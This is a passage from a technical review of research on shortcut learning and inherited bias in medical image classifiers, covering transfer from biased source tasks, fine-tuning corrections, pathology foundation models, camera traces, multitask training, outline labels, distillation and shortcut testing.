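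A comparison network trained on images of cats and dogs, with no people in them, was also slightly sensitive to people. Salman and colleagues suspect that other objects in the images caused this. Another possible reason is that the network was never trained to ignore people. Similarly, if no patient in the pneumonia source data has a pacemaker, the labels cannot be correlated with the device, but the encoder has not been trained to ignore it either. Source data in which the attribute varies independently of the label are safer than source data in which it never occurs.

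The last of these experiments used CelebA's celebrity photographs, with age as the label and gender as the attribute. The biased source set had 4,000 young women, 4,000 old men, 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women, and the unbiased one had 2,500 of each. Salman and colleagues adapted the models trained on these sets to 10,000 new faces, evenly split between young and old. Women made up all of the new faces in one version, 80% in another and half in a third.

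The model with the biased source remained more sensitive to gender in every version, whether its features were frozen or the whole model was fine-tuned. (The main text and appendix differ on whether one chart shows the 80% version or the equal one, but the appendix covers both.) So balanced data and full fine-tuning, which removed the inherited bias in the case of the yellow square, do not do so for every attribute. Gender affects the whole face and overlaps with signs of age, which probably makes it harder to unlearn than a patch of colour.

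The CelebA experiment with a frozen encoder shows a limit of last-layer retraining. It amounts to that method because the source and target tasks are the same and the new head is trained on balanced data.

The table combines these results with the Michigan ones. Freezing the encoder blocks part of a shortcut in the target data but preserves one it already contains.

| Where the shortcut is | Frozen encoder | Full fine-tuning |
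|---|---|---|
| Target data only | The head can use only the trace that the encoder supplies | The encoder can learn it |
| Source data only, attribute absent from the target data | Persists | Persists, usually more weakly |
| Source data only, attribute balanced in the target data | Partly persists | Removed for the yellow square, but not for gender |
| Both | The head can use it | The encoder keeps it or strengthens it |

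### Can better fine-tuning data correct the bias?

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) found that fine-tuned models can inherit bias, but that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data correct much of it. They used ResNet-50 and always trained every layer.

To create a strongly biased starting point, they trained one network to classify gender on CelebA. For comparison, they trained three others to detect hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all four on 1,024 images to recognise each of 11 other attributes, such as earrings or bags under the eyes. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, the share of people without the attribute whom the model labels as having it.

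Starting from the gender network gave more bias than starting from any of the other three networks for four of the 11 attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags). Inherited bias was more likely when the new label was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data and when gender was easier to detect than the label. Fine-tuning on more images weakened the inherited bias. The choice of starting network stopped mattering at around 512 images for earrings, but only at around 4,096 for eye bags.

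The hospital's problem fits these conditions fairly closely. Its heart-failure data are small and strongly skewed, and a pacemaker is easier to see than early heart failure. On this evidence, fine-tuning a biased network on a few hundred such patients would probably not remove the bias.

Wang and Russakovsky tested a correction by varying the share of women among people with eye bags in the fine-tuning data, while keeping it at 20% in the test data. They started from MoCo, a network pretrained without labels. The table gives the results for 1,024 fine-tuning images. A gap of −0.46 means the false positive rate was 46 percentage points higher for men.

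| Women's share of eye-bag images in fine-tuning | AUROC, new images collected | Gap, new images collected | AUROC, existing images reweighted | Gap, existing images reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

Collecting new images worked better than reweighting the existing ones, but both reduced the gap a good deal. The fall in AUROC probably overstates how much the correction harmed the model. Gender still predicted eye bags in the test data, so a model that relied on it less lost a cue that happened to work there.

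The same result appeared in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, where chairs appeared mostly with men. A network pretrained to recognise places had an AUROC of 0.84 and a gap of −0.024. Raising women's share of the chair images from 20% to 40% reduced the gap to −0.002 and left the AUROC unchanged.

Fine-tuning can also make up for what pretraining never covered, because it changes the encoder's features instead of freezing them. Wang and Russakovsky adapted an ImageNet network to household objects in Dollar Street, a geographically diverse collection, using 128 images, of which 10% came from Dollar Street itself. The correct object was among the network's top five guesses 8.4% of the time, compared with 13.1% for a network pretrained on more diverse images. When they raised the Dollar Street share to 20%, the ImageNet network reached 21.7%.

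### Why the two papers disagree

Wang and Russakovsky think the difference probably arose because Salman and colleagues froze layers. That fits the yellow square result, where balanced data removed the bias only when every layer could change. It doesn't explain the CelebA result, where the bias survived full fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced faces.

The two papers also set different standards. Salman and colleagues ask whether an adapted model is more sensitive to the attribute than one with a clean source, so they count even a small remaining bias as transfer. Wang and Russakovsky ask whether some mixture of fine-tuning data makes the gap acceptably small, and they recommend overcorrecting where that helps. A near-zero gap in false positive rates may mean that the new data offset the inherited bias without removing it from the features. The mixture needed differs between tasks, and finding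 it requires validation images labeled with the attribute.

The source tasks may also matter. Salman and colleagues' source network had learned to predict age partly from gender and then had to predict age again, so its features, which mixed age and gender, were already useful, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's gender network had to learn a new task. Neither paper tests this explanation.

Correcting the bias through the target data, like last-layer retraining, requires patients who break the pattern and a record of the attribute. Frozen transfer is meant for hospitals that lack these. In their target data, an inherited pacemaker detector helps predict the label, so fine-tuning would only strengthen it. These hospitals therefore depend most on an unbiased source task.

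### ImageNet or medical images as the source

Most medical encoders began as general ones, for which ImageNet was long the usual starting point. In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared ImageNet with RadImageNet, a collection of CT, MR and ultrasound images. They fine-tuned networks pretrained on each to detect lung masses on chest X-rays and CT scans, and atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) on X-rays. The target datasets each had only 248 to 500 images for training and validation combined.

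The team planted the shortcuts in the target data. For lung masses, they used a small text tag, a denoising filter and added noise. The effects of the filter and the noise were too faint to see. For atelectasis, the shortcut was female sex. Each shortcut appeared in a chosen share of the positive images, from none to all. They tested every network on images with the same pattern and on a reversed set in which every negative image had the shortcut.

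Models pretrained on ImageNet and RadImageNet did about equally well on the ordinary test images but differed widely on the reversed set. As the tag's correlation with lung masses on CT rose from none to complete, the AUROC with ImageNet pretraining fell from 0.84 to 0.02, meaning the network ranked almost every healthy image above almost every diseased one. With RadImageNet it fell to 0.22, still far below chance. For the denoising filter, the AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.01 with ImageNet, but only from 0.83 to 0.60 with RadImageNet. The difference between the two was smaller for patient sex, but statistically significant.

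Noise on X-rays was an exception, since networks pretrained on either source relied on it heavily. RadImageNet contains no X-rays, where noise varies independently from pixel to pixel rather than forming streaks as it does on CT scans. Juodelyte and colleagues suggest that networks pretrained on RadImageNet had not learned to ignore pixel-level noise. Pretraining on medical images thus protects against the nuisances in those images, but a hospital can't assume that it also protects against those in other types of scan.

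At least on CT, RadImageNet seems to have protected the networks more than ImageNet harmed them. Juodelyte and colleagues suggest that ImageNet pretraining leaves a network ready to detect tags, because text is a useful cue in some ImageNet classes, such as computer keyboards. But on the CT data, networks with random starting weights did about as badly as the ImageNet ones. On the X-rays, the networks with random starting weights seemed robust only because they called every image negative.

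None of these encoders was frozen. The results show that the source affects which shortcuts a network learns even when training on the target data can change every layer. The source would presumably have more influence on a frozen encoder.

### A source can favour a shortcut without a biased label

Several members of the same team looked for the mechanism in *Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging* (Lu, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2024). Any image is a sum of patterns at different spatial frequencies, low for broad shapes and high for fine detail. Lu and colleagues calculated how strongly a network's loss responds to small changes at each frequency. ImageNet networks responded most to middle and high frequencies, and RadImageNet networks to low ones. This difference largely remained after fine-tuning on 375 CT or knee MR images. Noise and denoising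 mainly affect the middle and high frequencies, where the ImageNet networks were more sensitive.

Lu and colleagues then edited the source images. Removing fine detail from ImageNet made the fine-tuned networks about as robust to these shortcuts as those from the original RadImageNet, or more so. Strengthening the high frequencies in RadImageNet made the networks learn the shortcut. This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, although the ImageNet edit changed the classes as well as the images. The original classes were too hard to tell apart without fine detail, so the team merged them into three broad ones.

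ImageNet's labels have nothing to do with CT noise, so ImageNet is unbiased in the sense used so far. But it still prepares a network to detect that noise, because telling similar classes apart takes fine detail. A source task can therefore be uncorrelated with the shortcut and still be a poor choice. If the target shortcut is a blur or a noise setting, a source diagnosis that depends on broad shapes, such as an enlarged heart, should protect better than one that depends on fine texture. The Michigan team used pneumonia, which shows mainly in texture, to protect against a blur filter, and this may be one reason the model still relied partly on the easy filter.

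### Pathology models that group tissue by hospital

Foundation models have since replaced ImageNet pretraining in much of this work, and researchers have tested them most thoroughly in pathology. Zhang's classifiers could distinguish hospitals using such models' features, but this does not show whether the hospital or the tissue has more influence on which images a model represents as similar.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) introduced a robustness index to measure this. The index is computed from each image's neighbours, the k images with the most similar features. It divides the number of neighbours with the same tissue or cancer type by the number from the same medical centre, with both counts summed over all images. If 15 of 25 neighbours share the tissue type and 20 share the centre, the index is 0.75. Of the ten models in that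 study, only Virchow2 scored above 1, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025). Classifiers built on the features also tended to confuse an image with images of other types from the same centre.

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, turned the idea into a public benchmark, PathoROB, which covers 28 tissue and cancer types from 34 medical centres. They tested 20 models and found none fully robust. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* gives a range of 0.463 to 0.877 on the benchmark's revised index, which isn't comparable with the earlier ratio. Models with more training data tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.69).

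The final version appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the authors work, a classifier could identify the hospital from the features with 88% to 98% accuracy. In a dataset of normal and cancerous tissue from two centres, the features of one model, Phikon-v2, separated the images first by centre, while those of Virchow2 separated them first by whether the tissue was cancerous and then by centre. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue in the training data. Correcting the features afterwards reduced such errors but did not eliminate them.

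These differences are useful for choosing an encoder if they reflect the encoder and not the test. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) applied a new measure to 20 models on three benchmarks and found that the models ranked in nearly the same order each time, with a correlation of about 0.90. Newer models may also be better. *Atlas 2* (2026) reports that its models are the most robust so far, but the company Aignostics helped to develop both those models and PathoROB, so an independent test would carry more weight.

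Developers can also adapt an existing encoder. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of added weights on strongly altered versions of the images. The resulting features showed fewer signs of the dataset an image came from.

### Where camera traces come from

Studies of pathology models show that features can encode which hospital an image came from, but not what in the training causes this. Experiments on ordinary photographs give clearer evidence of the cause. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) showed that the features of general image encoders carry traces of the camera model and of JPEG compression, and that these traces affect which images the encoders treat as similar.

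In August 2026, much of the same team offered an explanation in *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), arguing that the traces are shortcuts for the pretraining labels. For example, in a large set of captioned photographs, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, so traces of the lens help to predict the caption.

In one experiment, researchers varied how strongly JPEG compression settings correlated with ImageNet classes. They assigned one of 22 settings to each class and recompressed every image with either its class's setting or a random one. They then trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the dataset and measured how well a linear classifier could identify the setting from the network's frozen features. When the settings were random, the classifier did little better than chance. It improved as the correlation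 grew, and the network's accuracy on ordinary images fell once the correlation was strong.

When the attribute varied independently of the source labels, the encoder retained almost none of it, which is good evidence for the assumption behind frozen transfer. This is a better result than the partial suppression that Hermann and Lampinen found with shape, texture and colour. But the assumption is hard to meet. The network trained on the original ImageNet encoded the compression setting more strongly than the one trained with random settings, even though the natural association between setting and label in ImageNet is tiny (Cramér's V is 0.047, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). In a larger version of ImageNet, V is 0.067, and networks trained on that version were consistently more sensitive to the settings.

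Networks trained on images whose compression varied by class also encoded resizing, camera make and aperture more strongly, though nobody had tied those attributes to the labels. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that the network learns to use faint pixel-level traces in general. In a hospital, a source task biased toward one scanner setting could therefore leave the encoder sensitive to another.

The same pattern appeared with real camera data. Stojnić and colleagues drew three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs, with associations between camera settings and subject of 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. The stronger the association, the more the camera interfered with recognising the subject, but the results for predicting the settings from the features were less clear.

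Encoders trained without labels can also pick up bias. DINOv2 is among the general encoders least sensitive to the camera, but it learns by matching altered views of the same image, and camera traces can help with the matching. Pathology encoders often learn without labels too, and a hospital's staining could help them in the same way. Training with text seems to have opposite effects in the two fields. BIFOLD reports that models trained on images and text were among the most robust in pathology, while in photography such models were among the most sensitive to the camera. This may be because pathology reports contain less information about the scanner than captions do about the camera, but no one has tested this.

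### Checking a source task

The basic check is to tabulate the source label against the attribute. For the pneumonia task, this means comparing pneumonia rates in patients with and without a pacemaker. A summary coefficient can mislead if the attribute is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a pacemaker, and 40 of those 100 have pneumonia, as do 270 of the other 900. The rates are 40% and 30%, so pneumonia is a third more common in patients with the device, yet Cramér's V is only 0.06. The sample is also too small to estimate the difference precisely, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 20 percentage points. Finding no significant correlation is therefore weak evidence that a source task is unbiased.

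A hospital that receives only the encoder can't make this table, but it can use its own patients to fit a linear classifier for the attribute and to test the finished model on a reversed set like the one Juodelyte and colleagues used.

A third check is to add the attribute to images and see whether the predictions change, as Weng and colleagues did with pacemakers. Salman and colleagues suspected that ImageNet networks associate a chain-like pattern with fences and a yellow circle with tennis balls. They laid each pattern over the CIFAR-10 test images, which include neither class. Predictions shifted heavily toward particular classes in networks pretrained on ImageNet, whether the encoder was frozen or fine-tuned, but not in networks trained only on CIFAR-10. A hospital could run the same test with text tags, noise or blur, though age and sex are much harder to add to an X-ray.

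The table and the linear classifier both need the attribute's value for each patient. Two source datasets can have identical images and pneumonia labels and differ only in which patients had Medicaid. Without the insurance records, we can't determine whether pneumonia is correlated with insurance in either dataset. People reading the images can sometimes supply missing values by marking pacemakers or drains by hand, but only for things they can see and think to look for. Even large collections often lack the necessary records. For example, only about 40 million of the roughly two billion captioned images in Re-LAION-2B have camera data. Wang and Russakovsky focused on gender because annotations for it were available.

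Suppressing one image-processing attribute may also weaken others that were not recorded. When Stojnić and colleagues trained an extra layer to suppress JPEG traces in frozen features, the traces of resizing and of the camera also became weaker. Nothing suggests that this would work for a pacemaker or a patient's age.

Testing the finished model at another hospital requires no record of the attribute, and it can expose a shortcut that nobody suspected. The test works only if the correlation differs there, and a drop in performance doesn't identify the cause. Such tests are also uncommon. Phuntsho and colleagues could confirm independent external validation in only 173 of the 705 studies they reviewed.

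## What must be added before a second, unbiased task suppresses the shortcut?

A second task suppresses the shortcut only if something also limits how far the confounded labels can change the shared encoder. The strictest limit is freezing the encoder. Researchers have also tried looser limits, including a tight cap on the shared layer's capacity, labels that mark where the disease is, and a penalty for departing from a network trained on clean data.

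### Between joint training and freezing

Joint training and frozen transfer are the two ends of one scale. Take the multitask network and multiply the target task's gradient by a number λ, between 0 and 1, before it reaches the encoder. With a step size of η, each training step changes the encoder by the rule

θ ← θ − η × (gradient of L_s + λ × gradient of L_t)

while each head still learns from its own full gradient. At λ = 1 this is multitask training. At λ = 0 the heart-failure labels never reach the encoder, which learns from pneumonia alone. Once the encoder stops changing, the heart-failure head ends up where frozen transfer would have put it.

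A small λ does not block the shortcut if the encoder has ample capacity and training runs to the end. The argument about separate minima holds for any positive weight, so a λ of 0.01 only makes the encoder learn the pacemaker more slowly. Adam, a widely used optimiser, can remove even this delay. It divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, which cancels λ for any weight that only the heart-failure task is changing.

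The scale λ is more useful when the encoder has little capacity. Suppose the encoder in the earlier worked example can represent only one feature, c + k·s, where c is the clinical sign and s is the shortcut. The heart-failure head can't separate the two parts, so when they disagree, its predictions follow c if k is below 1 and s if k is above 1. In joint training the best k is above 1. It drops below 1 once λ is less than about 0.64, and at λ = 0.1 it is about an eighth. It reaches zero only at λ = 0, because a small amount of s helps the heart-failure predictions and barely harms the pneumonia predictions.

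Jabbour and colleagues tuned one dense block on the heart-failure labels, then two, then three, in effect setting λ to 1 in the upper layers and 0 in the lower ones. No one seems to have published results for intermediate values of λ on medical images.

### Reconstructing the input as a second task

In *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023) directly tested the role of capacity. Their second task needs no labels. They train the network to recover an input from a noisy copy, which is similar to how many encoders are pretrained.

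Their argument for this task starts with a core feature, which corresponds to a clinical sign, and a spurious one. The core feature has a mean of +1 or −1, depending on the label, and the spurious feature has a mean of +1 or −1, depending on the attribute. If attribute and label usually match in training, and the spurious feature varies less around its mean, it is the cleaner indicator of the label and a linear classifier will rely on it. Reconstruction has the opposite preference. To recover a feature with variance σ² from its noisy copy, the best linear predictor multiplies the copy by

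w = (σ² + 1) / (σ² + 1 + σ_noise²)

where the 1 is the square of the mean. The weight rises with σ², since a larger share of the noisy copy is then signal. In their synthetic data the variances are 0.6 for the core feature and 0.1 for the spurious one, with a noise variance of 1, so the weights are 0.62 and 0.52.

This preference depends on how much a feature varies, not on its clinical meaning. In the worked example, c and s vary equally, so reconstruction would favour neither. A bright metal device varies more from patient to patient than a faint haze in the lungs, so reconstruction could favour the device. The derivation also treats each feature separately, although a network can partly rebuild one feature from another that usually accompanies it. This matters because the second task uses the same confounded images as the first, so it is not an unbiased source task as pneumonia was in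 the Michigan study.

For the synthetic test, Kulkarni and colleagues generated 1,000 training examples, with the attribute matching the label in 900. The network had a shared layer with one weight for each of the two features, followed by a head for each task. They fixed the total size of the shared weights at either 0.1 or 10. They also fixed the size of the reconstruction head so it could not make up for small shared weights. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

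| Training | Shared weights total 0.1 | Shared weights total 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 64.2% | 48.3% |
| Classification and reconstruction | 94.0% | 0.0% |

Under the tight limit, the two features share a small total, and reconstruction shifts that total toward the core feature. Under the loose limit, the total is large enough for both, so the classifier can use the spurious feature freely. The classifier then got every example wrong in at least one group, which was worse than its result with no second task.

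The 94.0% is slightly higher than the published settings should allow. With a core variance of 0.6, no linear classifier would be expected to exceed about 90% in its worst group, so 0.6 was probably the standard deviation. The difference between the two limits is far too large for this to matter.

### Much smaller gains on real data

The same approach helped much less on real photographs. Kulkarni and colleagues started from a pretrained vision transformer, and the second task was to fill in hidden patches of the image. They used an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the shared features to the loss, instead of fixing the size of the shared weights. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, where the background usually predicts the type of bird. Each figure is a mean over five runs, and all methods used group labels on the validation images to choose the final model.

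| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.4% | 1.4 |
| L1 penalty alone | 86.4% | 1.4 |
| Second task alone | 85.3% | 2.4 |
| Second task and L1 penalty | 87.5% | 2.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 85.9% | 2.5 |
| Group DRO | 93.9% | 0.7 |

Just Train Twice trains one network, then trains another with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Group DRO minimises the loss on the worst-performing group and requires a group label for every training image.

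The second task made no difference without the penalty. The two together added 2.1 percentage points, only about one and a half standard errors, and the penalty alone added 1.0. Group DRO added 8.5, so a hospital that has recorded the attribute would do better to use it in training through group DRO.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 80.1% (standard deviation 4.6) to 83.3% (standard deviation 3.4) without group labels. The paper reports the same mean and standard deviation for plain multitask training as for standard training, so one of those entries may be a copying error.

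Much of the combination's apparent gain on text may come from comparing it with a baseline from another team's experiments. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, the combination scored 68.2%, compared with the other team's 61.3% for standard training. When Kulkarni and colleagues ran standard training themselves on a 5% sample of the comments, it scored 67.4%, and the combination scored 69.4%.

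The strength of the penalty is also hard to set. The paper recommends weak penalties, but its sensitivity analysis supports this only for the comments. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy tended to be higher with stronger penalties (a rank correlation of 0.41). A hospital would have to tune the penalty on its own data, which is no easier than tuning weight decay if the validation patients have the same skew as the training patients.

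### Marking where the disease is

A more direct way to favour the clinical sign is to show the network where it is. If the label only records whether the lung has collapsed, a network that detects chest drains will be right for most patients. But a drain and a collapsed lung mostly occupy different parts of an X-ray, so a network that relies on the drain will mark the wrong pixels when it has to mark those that show the collapse.

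Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity*, tested this with 12,047 chest X-rays, 2,669 of which showed a pneumothorax that experts had outlined. They trained networks on yes-or-no labels, on boxes drawn around the disease, or on the full outlines. They measured AUROC on all the test images, and again on only those that showed a pneumothorax without a chest drain or a drain without a pneumothorax. They repeated the experiment with 2,594 photographs of skin lesions, divided so that the correlations between melanoma and seven artefacts, including hair, rulers and ink marks, were reversed between training and testing.

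| Training labels | All X-rays | X-rays where drain and disease disagree | Skin lesions, correlations reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Boxes | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Outlines | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

Just Train Twice, with yes-or-no labels, scored 0.56 on the difficult X-rays and 0.44 on the skin lesions. Training with outlines worked far better and didn't require any record of which patients had drains.

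Some of the gain could have come from other changes. The networks trained on yes-or-no labels were ResNet-50s, while those trained on boxes and outlines had a different architecture and were also trained on altered copies of the images. The comparison between boxes and outlines is more reliable because only the labels differed. Outlines beat boxes by 0.10 on the X-rays and by 0.42 on the skin lesions, so precise location seems to matter. The different architecture and altered images can't be enough by themselves, since the box networks did no better than the yes-or-no networks on the skin lesions.

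The boxes probably failed on skin because they were too loose, covering about 50% more of the image than the outlines and including many of the artefacts. Even with outlines, the networks relied most on artefacts that tend to lie over the lesion, such as hair, and least on dark corners, which rarely do. Saab and colleagues acknowledge that the method works poorly when differences are spread across the whole image. It would therefore do little to prevent shortcuts based on the blur filters in the Michigan study, and probably those based on age or sex.

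Saab and colleagues estimate that an outline takes 45 clicks and a box takes two. At one click per second and $100 an hour, labeling 10,000 positive images with boxes would cost about $280 more than giving them yes-or-no labels, and outlining them would cost about $12,200 more. Even a small number of outlines or boxes helps. With 600 training images, outlines scored 0.66 on the difficult X-rays and boxes 0.65, compared with 0.46 for yes-or-no labels on the full training set.

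Their networks learned to mark the disease instead of diagnosing it. Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Classification*, trained a vision transformer on both tasks together. The model divides an image into 196 patches and builds one summary vector, which the diagnosis head uses. A second head outlines the disease from the patch features. To see whether the diagnosis depended on the right region, they checked how often the patch most similar to the summary vector lay inside a box around the lesion.

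Joint training raised this share from 7% to 13% on breast ultrasound and from 4% to 12% on pneumothorax X-rays. On skin lesions it fell from 39% to 27%, even though the outlining head was very accurate there (overlap score 0.93 out of 1). The two heads can evidently succeed with different features, as expected from the argument about separate minima. Architecture mattered much more than the second task. A ResNet-50 trained on diagnosis labels alone scored 69%, 41% and 95% on the same three datasets.

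Bai and colleagues did not introduce a shortcut or reverse one, so their measure shows where the summary vector points but not what would happen if the correlation changed. The effect of joint training on accuracy is also uncertain. Joint training scored 85.6% on pneumothorax, but the paper gives the ordinary transformer's accuracy as 78.9% in one place and 84.7% in another.

Confining a network to the lesion may also remove useful context. Parmar et al. (2022), in *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization*, found that methods which confine a network to the abnormal region did no better than standard training on medical images from new sources. Parts of the background helped with the diagnosis. These methods needed wider masks that covered every relevant region, as well as more training data, to beat standard training. This is compatible with the drain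 results, because a network can stop using the drain and still lose accuracy elsewhere. For instance, a large pneumothorax can push the heart to one side, but an outline of the collapsed lung excludes the heart.

### Learning from a teacher trained on clean data

Distillation falls between freezing and joint training. It trains a student network to match the predictions of a teacher network. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland and colleagues trained the teacher on a small set of images without the shortcut and the student on a larger confounded set. Unlike in frozen transfer, the confounded labels can change every layer of the student, but the loss penalizes predictions that differ from the teacher's. The teacher learns the same diagnosis as the student, so the hospital needs some shortcut-free data for the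 target disease itself.

They apply the penalty inside the network as well as at its output. Small linear classifiers, called probes, predict the diagnosis from the features at several layers of both networks. If p is the student's predicted probability at some layer and q is the teacher's, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

which is zero when the two agree. The student minimises its ordinary loss plus the sum of these penalties. A student that uses the shortcut becomes much more confident than a teacher that doesn't, and the penalty grows.

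The student can still follow the shortcut if the penalty is too weak. In the worked example, the teacher uses only the clinical sign c, and the shortcut s agrees with every diagnosis in the student's data. With one penalty term at the output, the student's best weights are 1.07 on c and 1.40 on s, so it follows the shortcut when c and s disagree. Making the penalty five times as large changes the weights to 1.19 on c and 0.43 on s, and the student then follows the clinical sign.

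Boland and colleagues added three shortcuts, each perfectly correlated with pneumothorax, to 2,914 CheXpert images. The shortcuts were faint noise, a small square in a fixed place and a small square whose position varied. They trained the teacher on a fifth of the original images, about 580, without any shortcut. The table compares the student's AUROC on test images where the shortcut was equally common in both classes with that of a network trained entirely on clean images.

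| Shortcut | Standard training | Penalty at the output only | Penalty at the output and five inner layers | Clean training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Fixed square | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Moving square | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

On X-rays from another hospital's collection, the student scored 0.73 to 0.76, about the same as the network trained on clean data (0.74). Noise remained the hardest shortcut to suppress. At a threshold of 0.5, the share of diseased patients the student detected still differed by 38 percentage points between images with and without the noise, compared with 13 points for the network trained on clean data.

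The team concludes that guidance at the inner layers is critical. But every penalty term had the same weight, so adding layers also increased the total penalty. Judging from the worked example, a heavier penalty at the output might have some of the same effect. A test that held the total penalty constant would settle this.

Much of the benefit did not require a teacher trained on the disease. One comparison replaced the teacher with a penalty on confident predictions at the student's inner layers. The AUROCs were 0.64, 0.68 and 0.67 for the three shortcuts, which in each case was more than half of the full method's improvement over standard training. A teacher trained only on ImageNet did about as well, with AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.68. The remaining gain required a teacher trained on the disease, so a pneumonia network may not be enough to teach a heart failure model.

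These tests also had an advantage over the Michigan study because their stopping rule discouraged the shortcut. Training stopped according to the loss on validation images where the shortcut was balanced. The team removed this advantage in a test on synthetic brain scans, where an anatomical distortion accompanied the disease in 65% of cases in every part of the data. Distillation still narrowed the gap in detection rates significantly, though not to the level of clean training.

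The clean set can be small. On skin lesions, a teacher trained on 56 images substantially reduced the bias. A hospital with that many clean patients should compare the student with the teacher, since training on the confounded data adds nothing if the student only copies the teacher. The hospital could also use the same patients to fit a new head, as in last-layer retraining.

### Pretraining and exceptions to the pattern

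The second task can't steer an encoder toward the right features if the network can't learn that task. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained on Waterbirds from random starting weights, reconstruction with the L1 penalty reached a worst-group accuracy of only 12.0%, hardly better than standard training (10.1%) and far below Just Train Twice (49.9%). They suggest that 4,795 photographs were too few to learn reconstruction from scratch. This makes it more important to know whether the multitask network in the Michigan study had been pretrained on X-rays, which isn't clear.

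Good pretraining can also make the second task unnecessary. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, sentences that shared vocabulary usually did follow from each other, but in the test data they often did not. Adding related tasks raised the accuracy of BERT, an early language model, from 62.5% to 68.2%. RoBERTa, which had the same design but about ten times as much pretraining text, scored 74.1% alone and 72.8% with the added tasks. Medical encoders have improved a great deal since 2020, so joint training may have less to add now, but this is a guess based on old results on text.

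In a second experiment from the same study, the other tasks helped the model learn from rare exceptions in the target data, and hardly helped without those exceptions. Tu and colleagues trained BERT to recognise paraphrases from about 364,000 pairs of questions, where pairs made up of the same words nearly always meant the same thing. On test pairs with the same words and often different meanings, joint training raised accuracy from 36.1% to 45.9%. When they removed 228 training pairs that broke the pattern, accuracy with joint training fell to 38.2%. It was 44.3% when they instead removed 228 pairs at random, and also when they removed the exceptions from one of the added datasets.

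By these standards, the Michigan multitask network was unlikely to avoid the easier shortcuts. It had ample shared capacity and little need to measure the heart for the pneumonia task, and its heart-failure data contained no exceptions to learn from.

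## What changes when the second task is to predict the confounder itself?

A second head that predicts the confounder b controls how much the encoder represents b, instead of helping it learn signs of disease. Ordinary training makes the features encode b more strongly. To make them encode it less, developers reverse the head's gradient before it reaches the encoder, or penalise overlap between the features for the disease and the features for b. Both methods require a record of b for the training patients, but an unbiased second task does not.

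### One head, two directions

Write L_b for the loss of the head that predicts b. Each training step changes the encoder by the rule

θ ← θ − η × (gradient of L_t + γ × gradient of L_b)

while the head for b always learns from its own full gradient. If γ is positive, the encoder gets better at representing b. At γ = 0 the head has no effect on the encoder, and the network is an ordinary single-task model. A negative γ weakens the encoding of b, as in the gradient reversal that Zhang applied above frozen pathology features.

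A positive γ can turn a harmless attribute into a shortcut. In the earlier worked example, the prediction follows the clinical sign c as long as the encoder identifies the shortcut s correctly in fewer than 83% of patients. Training a head to predict s could raise that share above 83%, and the prediction would then follow s.

A negative γ reverses the gradient of the head that predicts s, which can push the encoder to discard c as well. Both variables follow the diagnosis, so they match in 77% of the target patients, and the head can predict the pacemaker fairly well from signs of heart failure alone. If pacemakers and heart failure were unrelated in the training data, c would carry no information about s, and reversing the gradient would not remove c.

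### Shortcut testing

*Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) used the scale γ to test whether a disease model uses a patient's age. If a model treats some age groups worse because it uses age as a shortcut, its unfairness should rise and fall with the amount of age information in its features. If the age information is incidental, changing the amount should make no systematic difference to its unfairness.

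They first measured how much age information an ordinary model encodes by training a network to detect pleural effusion on the NIH chest X-rays, freezing it, and fitting a linear head to predict age. The head was off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 6.4 years for a network trained only to predict age and 13.6 years for guessing the mean age for everyone. The effusion model therefore encoded age weakly.

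They then measured unfairness by fitting two logistic curves against age, one for the chance of detection among patients with effusion and one for the chance of a false alarm among patients without it. Separation is the average size of the two slopes. A separation of zero means the error rates have no steady trend with age, and 0.01 means the odds of a positive prediction change by about 10.5% per decade. Ordinary models for effusion and two other labels had separations of 0.01 to 0.02.

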